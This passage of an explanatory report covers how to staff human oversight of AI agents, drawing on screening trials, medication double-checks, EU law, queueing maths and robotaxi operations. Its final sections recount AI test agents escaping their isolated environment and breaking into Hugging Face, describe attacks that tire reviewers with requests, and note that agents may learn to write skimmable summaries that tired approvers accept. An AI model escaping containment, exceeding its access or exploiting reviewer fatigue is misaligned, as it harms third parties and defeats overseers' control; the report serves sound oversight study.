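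To find cancers the readers had missed, the researchers then waited two years and counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Sensitivity in the table is the same as the hit rate, and a specificity of 98.5 percent means a false-alarm rate of 1.5 percent.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
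| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, the hospital system found more cancers, raised no more false alarms and needed 44 percent less reading work from its radiologists.

The evidence on interval cancers is less clear than the publicity suggested. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* had "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline, based on 82 interval cancers against 93, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was at most 20 percent worse, and it narrowly succeeded, since the data rule out anything more than 18 percent worse. The higher sensitivity is statistically firmer. But Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have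 harmed the patient. Any such cancers among the extra ones found would raise the measured sensitivity without helping anybody.

The control group also provides evidence that two readers' misses are correlated. Two radiologists together missed 26 percent of the cancers. If their misses had been independent, each would have had to miss about half of all cancers alone. They more likely missed many of the same ones, partly because some tumours were barely visible or only grew after the scan.

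For organisations considering a second reviewer, MASAI supports using one on selected cases. It does not show that second readers are useless, because the scans that the program rated most suspicious still had two. The trial also cannot separate the effect of choosing which scans got two readers from the effect of the program's marks. A Korean study summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* suggests that the marks were at least partly responsible, because AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women in a programme where one radiologist reads each scan.

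Letting the program choose which cases get a second reader can leave out cases that people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the version used in MASAI on other screening data. It gave the top score of 10 to 87 percent of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45 percent of the interval cancers, which people had missed. More than half of the interval cancers would therefore have gone to a single reader. The same could happen in the claims office if the agent's own confidence determined which claims a second clerk reads, since its most confident errors would get the least scrutiny.

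Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the human and machine readings apart. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the program's result, and the program acted as a third reader. Any scan the program scored above a set risk level went to a consensus conference, where radiologists discuss doubtful cases, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that three readings were better than conventional reading by two radiologists. Replacing one of the two radiologists with the program was no worse than conventional reading and found 1.04 times as many cancers (between 1.00 and 1.09 times, allowing for chance). This is probably because a program that neither sees nor influences the radiologists' verdicts makes partly different mistakes.

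This is good evidence for a narrow kind of task. The radiologists looked for one disease on standardised images, and follow-up eventually revealed what they missed. A clerk who checks an AI agent's reasoning has a much less uniform job, and in many offices nobody learns about the errors that got through. None of these trials involved a language model or an agent.

### Double-checking medicines

Experience in hospitals suggests that second review can weaken in daily practice. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. The check is supposed to catch a wrong drug, dose or infusion rate that one nurse has missed.

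For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital rules required a double-check for 3,563 of them. Nurses completed the check for 93.5 percent of these, but it was independent for only 36 doses, or 1 percent. For the other 92.5 percent it was "primed", meaning that the first nurse told the second something that could influence the answer, for instance by reading the dose out and asking whether it was right.

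When the rules required a double-check, doing one made no statistically significant difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a check, but the data were consistent with anything from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. The comparison group was small because nurses seldom skipped a required check. The study therefore can't rule out a useful effect of primed checks, and its 36 independent checks provide almost no evidence about whether those help.

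Where double-checking was optional, nurses chose to do it for about a quarter of the doses, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower for those doses. Because the checks weren't assigned at random, the difference may reflect more careful nurses asking for more checks. But nurses probably also ask for help with riskier doses, which would make checking look less effective than it is. A check plausibly works better when the person asking for it has a real doubt.

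Other research on double-checking medicines has found equally weak results. A review by Koyama, Maddox and Li (2020), *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only one high-quality study in which double-checking reduced errors, and none in which it reduced harm to patients. An older comparison, described in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one. That 29 percent drop is well short of the 49 percent that the second clerk in the invented office achieves with a correlation of 0.3. The researchers doubted that so small a difference mattered to patients.

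In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, teams practised emergencies on simulated children. Observers counted 29 errors that happened before the double-check and that the check could have stopped. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses went over the wrong step together and passed it. An emergency leaves little time to think, so this is close to a worst case, but it shows that two people can talk through a step together and miss the error in it.

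Nurses have understandable reasons for turning the check into a formality. A study of children's wards, *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, found that primed checks arose because two signatures were needed when staff and time were short. Some nurses also thought a second check was pointless for familiar medicines. One said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a free colleague among the main obstacles. Each nurse may also leave responsibility to the other, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation.

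Zhao and colleagues recommend that hospitals define an independent check, require it only in higher-risk situations, and provide the staff and technology to make it feasible. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems that record checks increased compliance in the few studies that tried them, but those studies were limited and inconsistent. Compliance can also be high when almost none of the checks are independent, as at the children's hospital.

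Software for reviewing AI outputs can hide the first reviewer's verdict until the second has entered one, and can require a reason for each verdict. This separation is harder on a hospital ward, where two nurses stand at the same trolley. The supervisor should then check how often the two reviewers disagree. Reviewers who each catch 70 percent of errors and raise false alarms on 5 percent of correct decisions should differ on roughly 8 percent of cases at r = 0.3. If they almost never differ, either they are seeing each other's answers or both are approving without reading. Nobody in these studies tried such software with AI agents, but it removes the most common fault that the hospital observers found.

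### Two people for a face match

EU law requires separate checks by two people for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people from features such as the face or voice without their active involvement. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, a deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two people, each with the necessary competence, training and authority, have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule applies from 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which lists it with the other postponed duties for Annex III systems.

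The rule covers fewer systems than "biometric" may suggest. Annex III, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as the face check that unlocks a phone. In examples published by the European Commission, whether the rule applies depends on whether people actively take part in the check. It applies if a stadium compares camera footage with a database after a fight to identify the offenders. A camera at the entrance that checks visitors against a list of banned people is not covered if they have to step up to it.

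*Recital 73*, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, justifies the rule by noting that an incorrect match can have serious consequences for the person concerned. To keep the burden light, the two people may come from different organisations, and one of them may be the person who operates the system. It can be enough for the system's logs to record their separate verifications automatically.

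Article 14(5) stops an action if either reviewer objects. This guards against acting on a false match, but sometimes a true match is dropped. If each person would wrongly confirm 30 percent of false matches, both would confirm the same false match 9 percent of the time if their judgements were independent, and 15.3 percent of the time if the correlation between them were 0.3. The real correlation may well be higher, because both people compare the same two photographs and a false match is often a close lookalike, since a system that searches a large database returns the faces most similar to the one in the picture.

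The Act requires the two people to verify separately, but neither Article 14 nor the recital forbids the second person from knowing the first person's answer. Two log entries a few seconds apart might therefore technically comply. A deployer that wants an independent check has to hide the first answer and, where possible, give the second person other evidence, such as where the suspect was at the time.

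The exception covers systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where EU or national law considers the two-person requirement disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so the exception may remove the safeguard where a mistake does the most damage. As Article 14(5) is worded, however, police in a country with no such law still need two people to confirm a match before they act on it.

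## How many overseers, and how to divide the work

Once an office has decided whether one or two people will read each case, it must work out how many people to hire. The number depends on how much checking there is, how long a case may wait and how much of a shift one person can spend concentrating. A first estimate calculated from these figures is usually too low, so the office should test the plan before relying on it.

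### From cases to clerks

The invented claims office has 30 cases an hour to check, at 3 minutes each, which makes 90 minutes of checking an hour. With two clerks, each is busy for 45 minutes of the hour, or 75 percent of the time.

The office chose the 75 percent limit itself. The remaining quarter of the shift leaves time for breaks, notes and queries, and absorbs busy hours. At 40 cases an hour, two clerks would have no spare time and could never clear a backlog, so the office should count cases hour by hour instead of dividing a day's total by eight. Lunch breaks also create a backlog, because 15 cases arrive in the half hour when one clerk is away and the other can check only 10.

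The 3 minutes should come from timing people who check carefully, because a clerk who approves cases without reading them will look efficient. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists oversaw a program that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the program's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades. An office that allows too little time per case may get spot checks while its managers believe every case is fully checked.

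Having a second person independently review every claim doubles the checking to 180 minutes per hour. Three clerks would have to read without a pause, so the office needs four to keep each of them busy 75 percent of the time. On the earlier assumptions about correlated misses, the two extra clerks would catch about 1.8 more errors a shift, or roughly nine paid hours per additional error caught. If only the fifth of claims with the largest sums got a second reading, the office would need 2.4 clerks, or three in practice.

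A week has 168 hours, so staffing one seat day and night takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Adding a second seat to the continuous watch on a power plant or a payment system therefore costs more than four salaries.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Robot researchers approach the same problem from the machine's side. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), used that word for the number of robots that one person can operate at once, and related it to how long a robot stays active and how long each interaction takes. In its simplest form:

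fan-out = (time the machine can be left alone + time per intervention) / time per intervention

Suppose the claims office runs ten agents. Each works on a claim for 17 minutes and then stops while a clerk checks the result for 3 minutes. The fan-out is 20 / 3, or 6.7 agents per clerk, so ten agents need 1.5 clerks, the same answer we got by counting cases.

That estimate is too high for a real clerk, mainly because it assumes that the agents take turns. If six agents finish at random moments, some will finish together and have to wait. The standard formula for a fixed group of machines sharing one attendant gives an average wait of 3.7 minutes per agent. The six would finish about 15 claims an hour instead of 18, although the clerk would still be idle a quarter of the time. Wang, Lewis and Chien, in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams* (2010), cite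 an earlier finding that even moderate variation in how long robots can be left alone may leave an operator waiting 90 percent of the time.

The formula also leaves out the time a person needs to get back into a task. Gao, Cummings and Solovey, in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2014), had people search a simulated disaster site through the cameras of many robots and mark victims on a map. Each operator did this once without any signal, once with a signal that suggested switching robots after 30 seconds on one, and once with the same signal followed 5 seconds later by a forced switch. Among operators with their own set of robots, victims waited an average of 103 seconds to be marked without any signal, 88 seconds with the suggestion and 129 seconds with the forced switch. Gao and colleagues think the forced switch may have slowed operators because they had to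 work out again what they were looking at.

The formula also assumes that a machine will ask for help whenever it needs it. An agent that misreads a policy won't ask, so someone has to check for such mistakes, and the calculation should include that time. Fan-out also depends on the task. In earlier experiments that Wang and colleagues describe, people who had to steer 12 robots and also look for victims were at or over their limit. Those who only had to look for victims found twice as many with the same number of robots.

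### One queue or two

With two clerks, the office can put all cases in one queue and let whoever is free take the next, or give each clerk half of the agents and a separate queue. Standard formulas for waiting lines show how much this choice matters, assuming that cases arrive at random, that most checks are short and a few are very long, and that both clerks work at the same speed.

With separate queues, each clerk receives 15 cases an hour and can check 20, so she is busy 75 percent of the time. The average number of cases on her desk, including the one she is reading, is 0.75 / (1 − 0.75), or 3. At 3 minutes per case, a new case waits 9 minutes on average.

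With a shared queue, a case waits only if both clerks are busy. The probabilities that neither, one or both are busy are in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 4.5, where 1.5 is the workload measured in clerks, and 4.5 is 1.5² / 2 divided by 0.25, the fraction of the clerks' time that is free. Both clerks are therefore busy 4.5 / 7, or 64 percent, of the time. While they are, the office clears 40 cases an hour and 30 arrive, so a case that has to wait waits an average of 60 / (40 − 30), or 6 minutes. The average over all cases, including those that don't wait, is 4.5 / 7 × 6, or about 3.9 minutes.

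The same calculation for quieter and busier hours shows why a limit on workload matters at least as much as the choice of queue:

| Cases per hour | Share of time each clerk is busy | Average wait, shared queue | Average wait, separate queues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 60% | 1.7 min | 4.5 min |
| 30 | 75% | 3.9 min | 9 min |
| 36 | 90% | 12.8 min | 27 min |
| 38 | 95% | 27.8 min | 57 min |

When a fifth more cases arrive than usual, the wait in the shared queue more than triples. If every check took exactly 3 minutes, the waits would be roughly half as long but would rise in the same way.

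The shared queue is faster because neither clerk can sit idle while cases wait for the other. Gao and colleagues warn that pooling is not always better, for example when operators differ in ability or effort. Saving five minutes also makes no difference to a customer who expects an answer within a week, though it matters more if an agent can't continue until somebody answers or a driverless car is blocking a street.

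Fixed assignment makes cases wait longer, but it lets people get to know their own systems. A clerk who reads the work of the same five agents every day may notice that one of them has begun to misread dates, while a clerk who gets cases from all ten in random order probably won't. Fixed assignment also makes clear who is responsible for noticing. A shared queue can still make a named clerk responsible for each case, but nobody is responsible for an agent's behaviour across cases unless the office appoints someone. Sharing responsibility for a whole screen is riskier, since people in the pair experiments loafed when they did that.

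Many offices could combine the two. Each clerk would own half of the agents and take the other clerk's cases only after they had waited, say, ten minutes.

### Robots in a shared pool

Experiments with people have found smaller differences than the formulas suggest. Michael Lewis's group at the University of Pittsburgh had pairs of people supervise 24 simulated search robots of the same kind, either 12 each or all 24 together.

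In the first comparison, people steered the robots by setting points for them to drive to. Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009) reported in *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* that pairs in which each person controlled 12 robots searched a larger area than pairs who shared control, but did not find more victims. The group then tested robots that planned their own routes, which improved results under both arrangements. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2010) called the effect of the arrangement itself "equivocal" in *Teams for Teams*. Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011) warned in *Process and performance in human-robot teams* that automatic route planning may have weakened the operators' situation awareness.

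People who share robots can organise themselves in different ways. Wang and colleagues studied 30 pairs who shared 24 robots and could divide the work as they liked. When the robots navigated on their own, 8 of 15 pairs ran the whole pool jointly and 3 split it in two. When people had to steer, 3 pairs ran it jointly and 9 split it. The remaining pairs switched between the two. Pairs who worked jointly found more victims and marked them more accurately than pairs who split the robots, but they also let more victims pass unmarked.

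Wang and colleagues concluded that the results favoured sharing authority over the whole pool. However, their comparison combined both kinds of robot, and most of the joint pairs had the robots that steered themselves. Like the joint pairs, pairs with those robots found more victims, marked them more accurately and missed more of them. When the analysis separated strategy from type of robot, the difference between strategies in victims found per area searched was still significant, but only just. The pairs also chose their own strategies, so better pairs may have preferred to work jointly.

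Gao and colleagues assigned twelve pairs to share 24 robots and gave each person in twelve other pairs 12 robots, in three 25-minute sessions. The two groups did not differ significantly in the number of victims found, missed or wrongly marked, although with so few pairs the study could have missed a moderate difference. People who shared the robots reported a lower workload. The reduction was clearest for the more heavily loaded partner, and the partners' individual scores differed more, which suggests that the stronger partner took over some of the weaker one's work. Sharing pairs talked for about three minutes per session, compared with less than one minute for the others, and those who talked more made fewer errors.

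On this evidence, a shared pool eases the burden on people more reliably than it improves their results. The robot operators had to spot victims on video, which takes no experience with a particular robot, so none of these experiments measured the loss of knowledge that fixed assignment is supposed to prevent. A clerk overseeing an AI agent may need experience with that agent to notice that its refusals have changed.

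### Trying the plan out

A simulation can represent lunch breaks, uneven days and clerks of different speeds, which formulas can't. Gao and colleagues built a discrete-event simulation, a program that creates events at random times, queues them, assigns them to operators and records what happens. An event that waited too long left the queue and counted as a missed victim. The researchers took the timings from their experiment and ran the program a thousand times for each arrangement. Its results did not differ significantly from those of the real pairs. Because the timings came from the same experiment, this doesn't show that the program could predict a new situation.

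The claims office could do the same with a month of records. It would first check that the simulation reproduces the waits customers had, and only then use it to test changing the number of clerks, merging the queues or adding a second reading. It should also simulate a bad day, such as one when an update makes the agents refer twice as many cases to people. Sixty cases an hour would take 180 minutes to check and need four clerks at the usual workload. The simulation would show how long two clerks would take to clear the backlog.

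Simulated clerks don't get tired or leave the work to a colleague, so where a mistake would be grave, organisations test staffing plans with real crews. American rules for nuclear control rooms are written for rooms that run only one or two reactors. The company NuScale designed a plant in which one room would run up to twelve small reactors, originally with six licensed operators. It had to test crews on demanding events in a simulator to convince the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that so few people could cope.

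### Seventy people for three thousand robotaxis

Driverless taxis are the largest current example of a few people supporting many AI systems. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they staff remote assistance, in which people advise the driving software in uncertain situations. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The fleet provided over 400,000 rides a week.

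This ratio is a poor estimate of fan-out because Waymo's agents don't watch the vehicles. A vehicle requests advice when something is ambiguous, and it keeps driving or pulls over if nobody answers. To estimate fan-out, we would need to know how often vehicles make these requests, but all seven companies refused to disclose this, according to Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The published figures give only an upper limit on agent time per ride. Seventy people on duty around the clock, never pausing between requests, could provide about 706,000 minutes a week, or less than 1.8 minutes per ride.

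In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo described a shared queue with some specialisation. Agents handle each request in seconds, then return to a general pool. Software matches each request with an agent certified for that type of task. A separate team of the most senior agents, all based in the United States, handles collisions, police and towing. Waymo sets its staffing using records of how many requests come in by city and time of day, along with forecasts of trips and mileage. The claims office needs the same kind of hour-by-hour count.

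A shared queue suits this work because each request is short, needs little history and concerns a vehicle that can wait. It still has weaknesses. Markey's office cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, which found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. One incident does not show how often such errors happen, but it contradicts the assurance that the vehicle will ignore dangerous advice. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate the industry's remote operations.

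Working hours vary widely between the companies. In its letter, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, described 12-hour day and night shifts on three or four days a week. This averages 42 hours a week, so staffing one seat around the clock takes exactly four people. Tesla's remote operators typically work 7.5 hours at the desk, with two 15-minute breaks and a 30-minute lunch, for at most five days in a row. Neither company published evidence of how well its operators perform in the last hour of a shift, which a planner would need before copying either pattern.

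### When every action needs approval

AI agents that write software or handle files often ask their user for permission before they act. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that these requests wear users out. For each one, the user has to understand the agent's plan, what it has already done and what the next step might damage, while also wanting the task finished. Because most requests are harmless, people slip into quick, habitual judgements and find it hard to return to careful thought when an unusual request arrives. This loss of attention is known as approval fatigue.

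Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could reinforce itself. If developers treat each approval as a sign that the agent did well and train it on those signs, the agent may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. Their paper argues from earlier research and users' own accounts, and reports no new experiment on how approvals get worse over a working day.

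*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both build AI agents, identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard program that asks a person for approval five times with one that asks about three hundred times. The second system is less safe because, by the last request, its reviewer is so used to clicking "approve" that a malicious action gets through. This result comes from a model of human attention, not a test with people, so it makes the direction of the effect plausible but doesn't establish how many requests are too many.

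Several remedies proposed by Mitchell and colleagues reduce the number of requests. The organisation can decide in advance what the agent may do without asking, let software check whatever needs no judgement, and have the agent finish a unit of work before a person reviews it. In the claims office, a rule that lets agents settle the simplest half of the cases alone would leave 120 cases, or 6 hours of reading. One clerk could then do the work in 75 percent of their working time, so the rule would save as much labour as a second clerk provides. If errors were spread evenly, however, 6 of the 12 wrong decisions would go out unread. The rule is only worth having if errors among the exempt cases are rarer or easier to correct.

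Other remedies protect the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks or between work with and without AI, and shifts that spread long or high-stakes work over several people. Occasionally working without AI also slows the loss of skill. The reviewer should have the expertise to judge the output and should not gain from its approval. Mitchell and colleagues would also remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. That is hard to reconcile with Waymo's practice of measuring its agents by handling time as well as correctness.

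A supervisor can look for signs of fatigue in the review records. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if reviewers spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones, their attention is probably slipping. Missing a seeded error is more direct evidence, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that it could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They concede that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which a company might use against its staff, and that people learn to satisfy whatever measure the company watches.

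The remedies also work against each other. Reviewing actions in batches means fewer interruptions but more to read at once, and rotation keeps people fresh but loses the familiarity that fixed assignment builds. Nobody has yet compared the remedies on people who oversee agents for weeks, so it makes sense for an office to introduce them one at a time and measure the hit rate before and after each.

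### When more people cannot help

Adding staff shortens the queue but doesn't make each check faster. With enough clerks, a claim in the invented office would never wait, but each check would still take 3 minutes. An agent that transfers money in one second will finish before any clerk has understood the transfer, so the office has to hold each payment until someone approves it, make payments reversible, or limit in advance what the agent can send.

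Hiring also fails to solve the problem of high volume, for a different reason. If the agents referred 1,000 decisions an hour, the office would need 67 clerks on duty to keep each at 75 percent. Each clerk would still face about 120 mostly correct decisions per shift, so adding clerks in proportion to the agents would leave them as exposed to fatigue as the original two. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition oversight saturation and notes that activity compounds with the number of agents. The condition can also persist unnoticed long before any particular failure, because someone still approves each request.

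At that point people can no longer check every action and have to oversee the system in other ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* lists several options, including reviewing an agent's plan before it starts, flagging actions that cannot be undone and redirecting an agent in the middle of a task. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) likewise treats auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering as separate practices. An audit happens after the work is finished, so people can do it at their own speed, but it suits actions that the organisation can still reverse.

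Having people approve every action is an even weaker safeguard when someone is attacking the system. The Singapore document describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers with requests or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. An attacker who can generate requests with almost no effort can exhaust a staff of any size, so the defence has to limit how many requests reach people.

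## Who decides, who can stop the system, and who answers for it

Limiting the number of requests protects the clerks' attention, but somebody still has to act on what they notice. Suppose the invented claims office has two clerks, an analyst and a supervisor, and all four see that the agents have started refusing more water damage claims. The clerks may think this is the analyst's business. The analyst may be waiting for a clerk to complain, and the supervisor may assume that someone would have told her if it mattered. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could.

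### Two overseers for one hiring program

Gaube and colleagues wrote down the roles and the thresholds for acting in the hiring example, and noticed that two overseers might each leave the matter to the other. They concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions and that the organisation needed a way to hold each overseer to account.

The completed template suggests how such a gap could open. The hiring manager can't switch the program off, but the technical staff and compliance officers can. All of them must report problems to one another, but each decides whether to intervene, and no threshold or deadline requires the technical staff or compliance officers to stop the program.

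The best-known evidence that people leave matters to each other comes from a 1968 experiment that did not involve AI. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom, and one of the voices seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought that only they could hear it, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62 percent when they believed one other person was listening, and to 31 percent with four others. The other voices were recordings, but if members of a real group had each behaved like these students, independently of each other, the chance that at least one would help would have been 1 − 0.38², or 86 percent, with two listeners and 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 percent, with five, about the same as with one listener.

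The experiment had only 52 students, and none of them had been given the job of listening for seizures. Overseers are given the job of watching for problems, which should weaken the effect. But the effect probably returns wherever two job descriptions include the same duty.

### The case for one accountable person

When one named person is responsible for overseeing an AI system, she knows that no one else will act if she doesn't, and everyone else knows whom to tell. She can decide without calling a meeting, and the organisation can give her the information and authority she needs, which is hard to do for a group whose membership changes with the rota. When something goes wrong, investigators can ask one person what she knew and when. The chemical-plant experiments support part of this argument, since pairs did better than single operators only when each person expected feedback on their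 own work.

In hospitals in England and Wales, a whole team treats each admitted patient, but one named consultant is responsible for the patient. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) examined how these clinical teams make decisions, to help identify what AI might disrupt.

The organisation may pick someone who can't control what she answers for. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator light misled the operators because it showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, and the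 valve had stuck open. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in a confusing situation. Much of the blame in both cases fell on the operators, and Elish argues that such accounts neglect how designers and managers had shaped their situation.

A clerk in the claims office could easily end up in the same position. If two clerks split the queue, each reads 120 cases a shift, of which about 6 are wrong. A clerk who catches 70 percent of the errors will miss an average of 1.8 a shift, even when working as carefully as anyone can expect. If the office holds her responsible for every error she misses, it is blaming her for the results of its own staffing plan. It can fairly hold her responsible for opening the file before she approves a claim and for reporting what she finds.

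### The case for spreading responsibility

Any single overseer may be incompetent, tired, absent or under pressure from a manager who wants the queue cleared. The legal scholar Johann Laux argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024) that research gives little reason to expect overseers to be reliable, so institutions should plan for their failure. Democracies have long limited officials' terms, divided their powers, demanded reasons for their decisions and let courts review them, because they don't want to depend on the character of whoever holds the post. Laux proposes similar principles for AI oversight, including justification, collective decisions, limits on what any one body may do, and accountability.

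On this view, separate layers of oversight check the overseers as well as the AI system. In the claims office, the analyst would review the errors the clerks let through, and the compliance officer would see the analyst's figures. Neither would report to the manager responsible for speed, because reviewers with the same incentives as the clerks would tend to excuse the same errors.

Knowledge is also spread across people. Morgan and colleagues point out that clinicians from several disciplines reach decisions together, and that each may remain liable for their own field even when the senior doctor is accountable for the result. They work through an example and do not measure how well such teams catch mistakes. They also identify a practical obstacle to adding AI specialists, citing a health service report that hospitals paid many digital staff on administrative grades and had few in senior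 positions. A data scientist of that rank who doubts a diagnostic program may find it hard to overrule a consultant who likes it.

Each additional layer also gives the others one more group of people to rely on. The two cases are compatible if the office assigns each duty to one named person. People with separate duties can each see what only they will be blamed for missing, whereas giving four people the same duty brings back the problem of the seizure experiment. One more person has to answer for the arrangement as a whole, including whether the clerks have enough time.

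### Different duties for each member

In an airline crew, one pilot flies, either by hand or through the autopilot, while the other monitors. Monitoring includes handling the radio, reading out checklists, comparing the instruments with the plan and saying aloud when something deviates. The pilots can swap roles from one flight to the next, but the captain remains in command and has the final say in either role.

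The claims office could divide the work the same way, with one clerk deciding cases while the other compares finished decisions with the original documents. They would swap at midday. Because the jobs differ, neither clerk could leave the work to the other, and the monitoring clerk would have something to examine instead of watching a screen where little happens. The experiments on pairs did not test this arrangement, although Skitka's co-pilots did have their own task, which was arithmetic.

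When duties are divided, cases can be missed where one person's responsibility ends and another's begins. In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic control example, each controller is responsible for a sector of airspace and also for dangers at its boundary with the next one. Supervisors look for conflicts across sectors and spread the traffic evenly. An office needs a similar boundary rule for claims that pass from one agent to another, or from the day shift to the evening shift.

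### What OpenAI knew, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives dates for the warnings and for what people did about them:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent with internet access that the rules did not allow |
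| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required |
| 5 July | A second alert. Responders find a serious compromise and take the affected server offline |
| 7 July | The evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
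| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A third alert. OpenAI investigates |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model chiefly involved |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in, and four from the public announcement, to learn that its own agents were responsible. By then Hugging Face had ended the attack itself, two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The connection came out almost by accident. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials OpenAI had found during its investigation, and learned that Hugging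 Face had already cancelled them.

Different staff at OpenAI saw part of the problem on three occasions before the break-in. In June, the on-call staff knew that an evaluation was behaving in ways nobody had intended, but judged that it could continue. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise how significant the agents' activity was. OpenAI later planned to specify which teams must take part in such a response, and who has the authority to pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. This suggests that the authority to do these things had been unclear.

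A pattern in three alerts is easier to see now that we know what happened, and OpenAI says that some early signals could have prompted a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight". Outsiders have also checked less of this part of the story than of the break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The advice of 27 June and the week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents fall outside those dates.

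### How OpenAI staffs the watch now

OpenAI's later documents describe software doing nearly all of the monitoring and people making some of the decisions. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the order of review. Probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can read the whole transcript and decide whether a person needs to see it. Human responders handle the remaining cases. This keeps the number of alerts manageable, but the responders will miss anything the software doesn't flag, which is another form of the omission error.

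According to the incident report, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If this rule had applied on 27 June, the on-call staff could have let the activity continue only with proof that it was harmless.

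Since November 2026 a central system called Control Room has carried out the stop at OpenAI. The company's *Control Room* reports that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each research job has an identification number, and the servers that run the models check whether that number still has permission. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, adds that all requests fail if Control Room breaks down, so the models stop then too. Either a researcher or a monitoring system can order a stop, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The article also notes that OpenAI has not published how often the system has been used or how many stops were false alarms.

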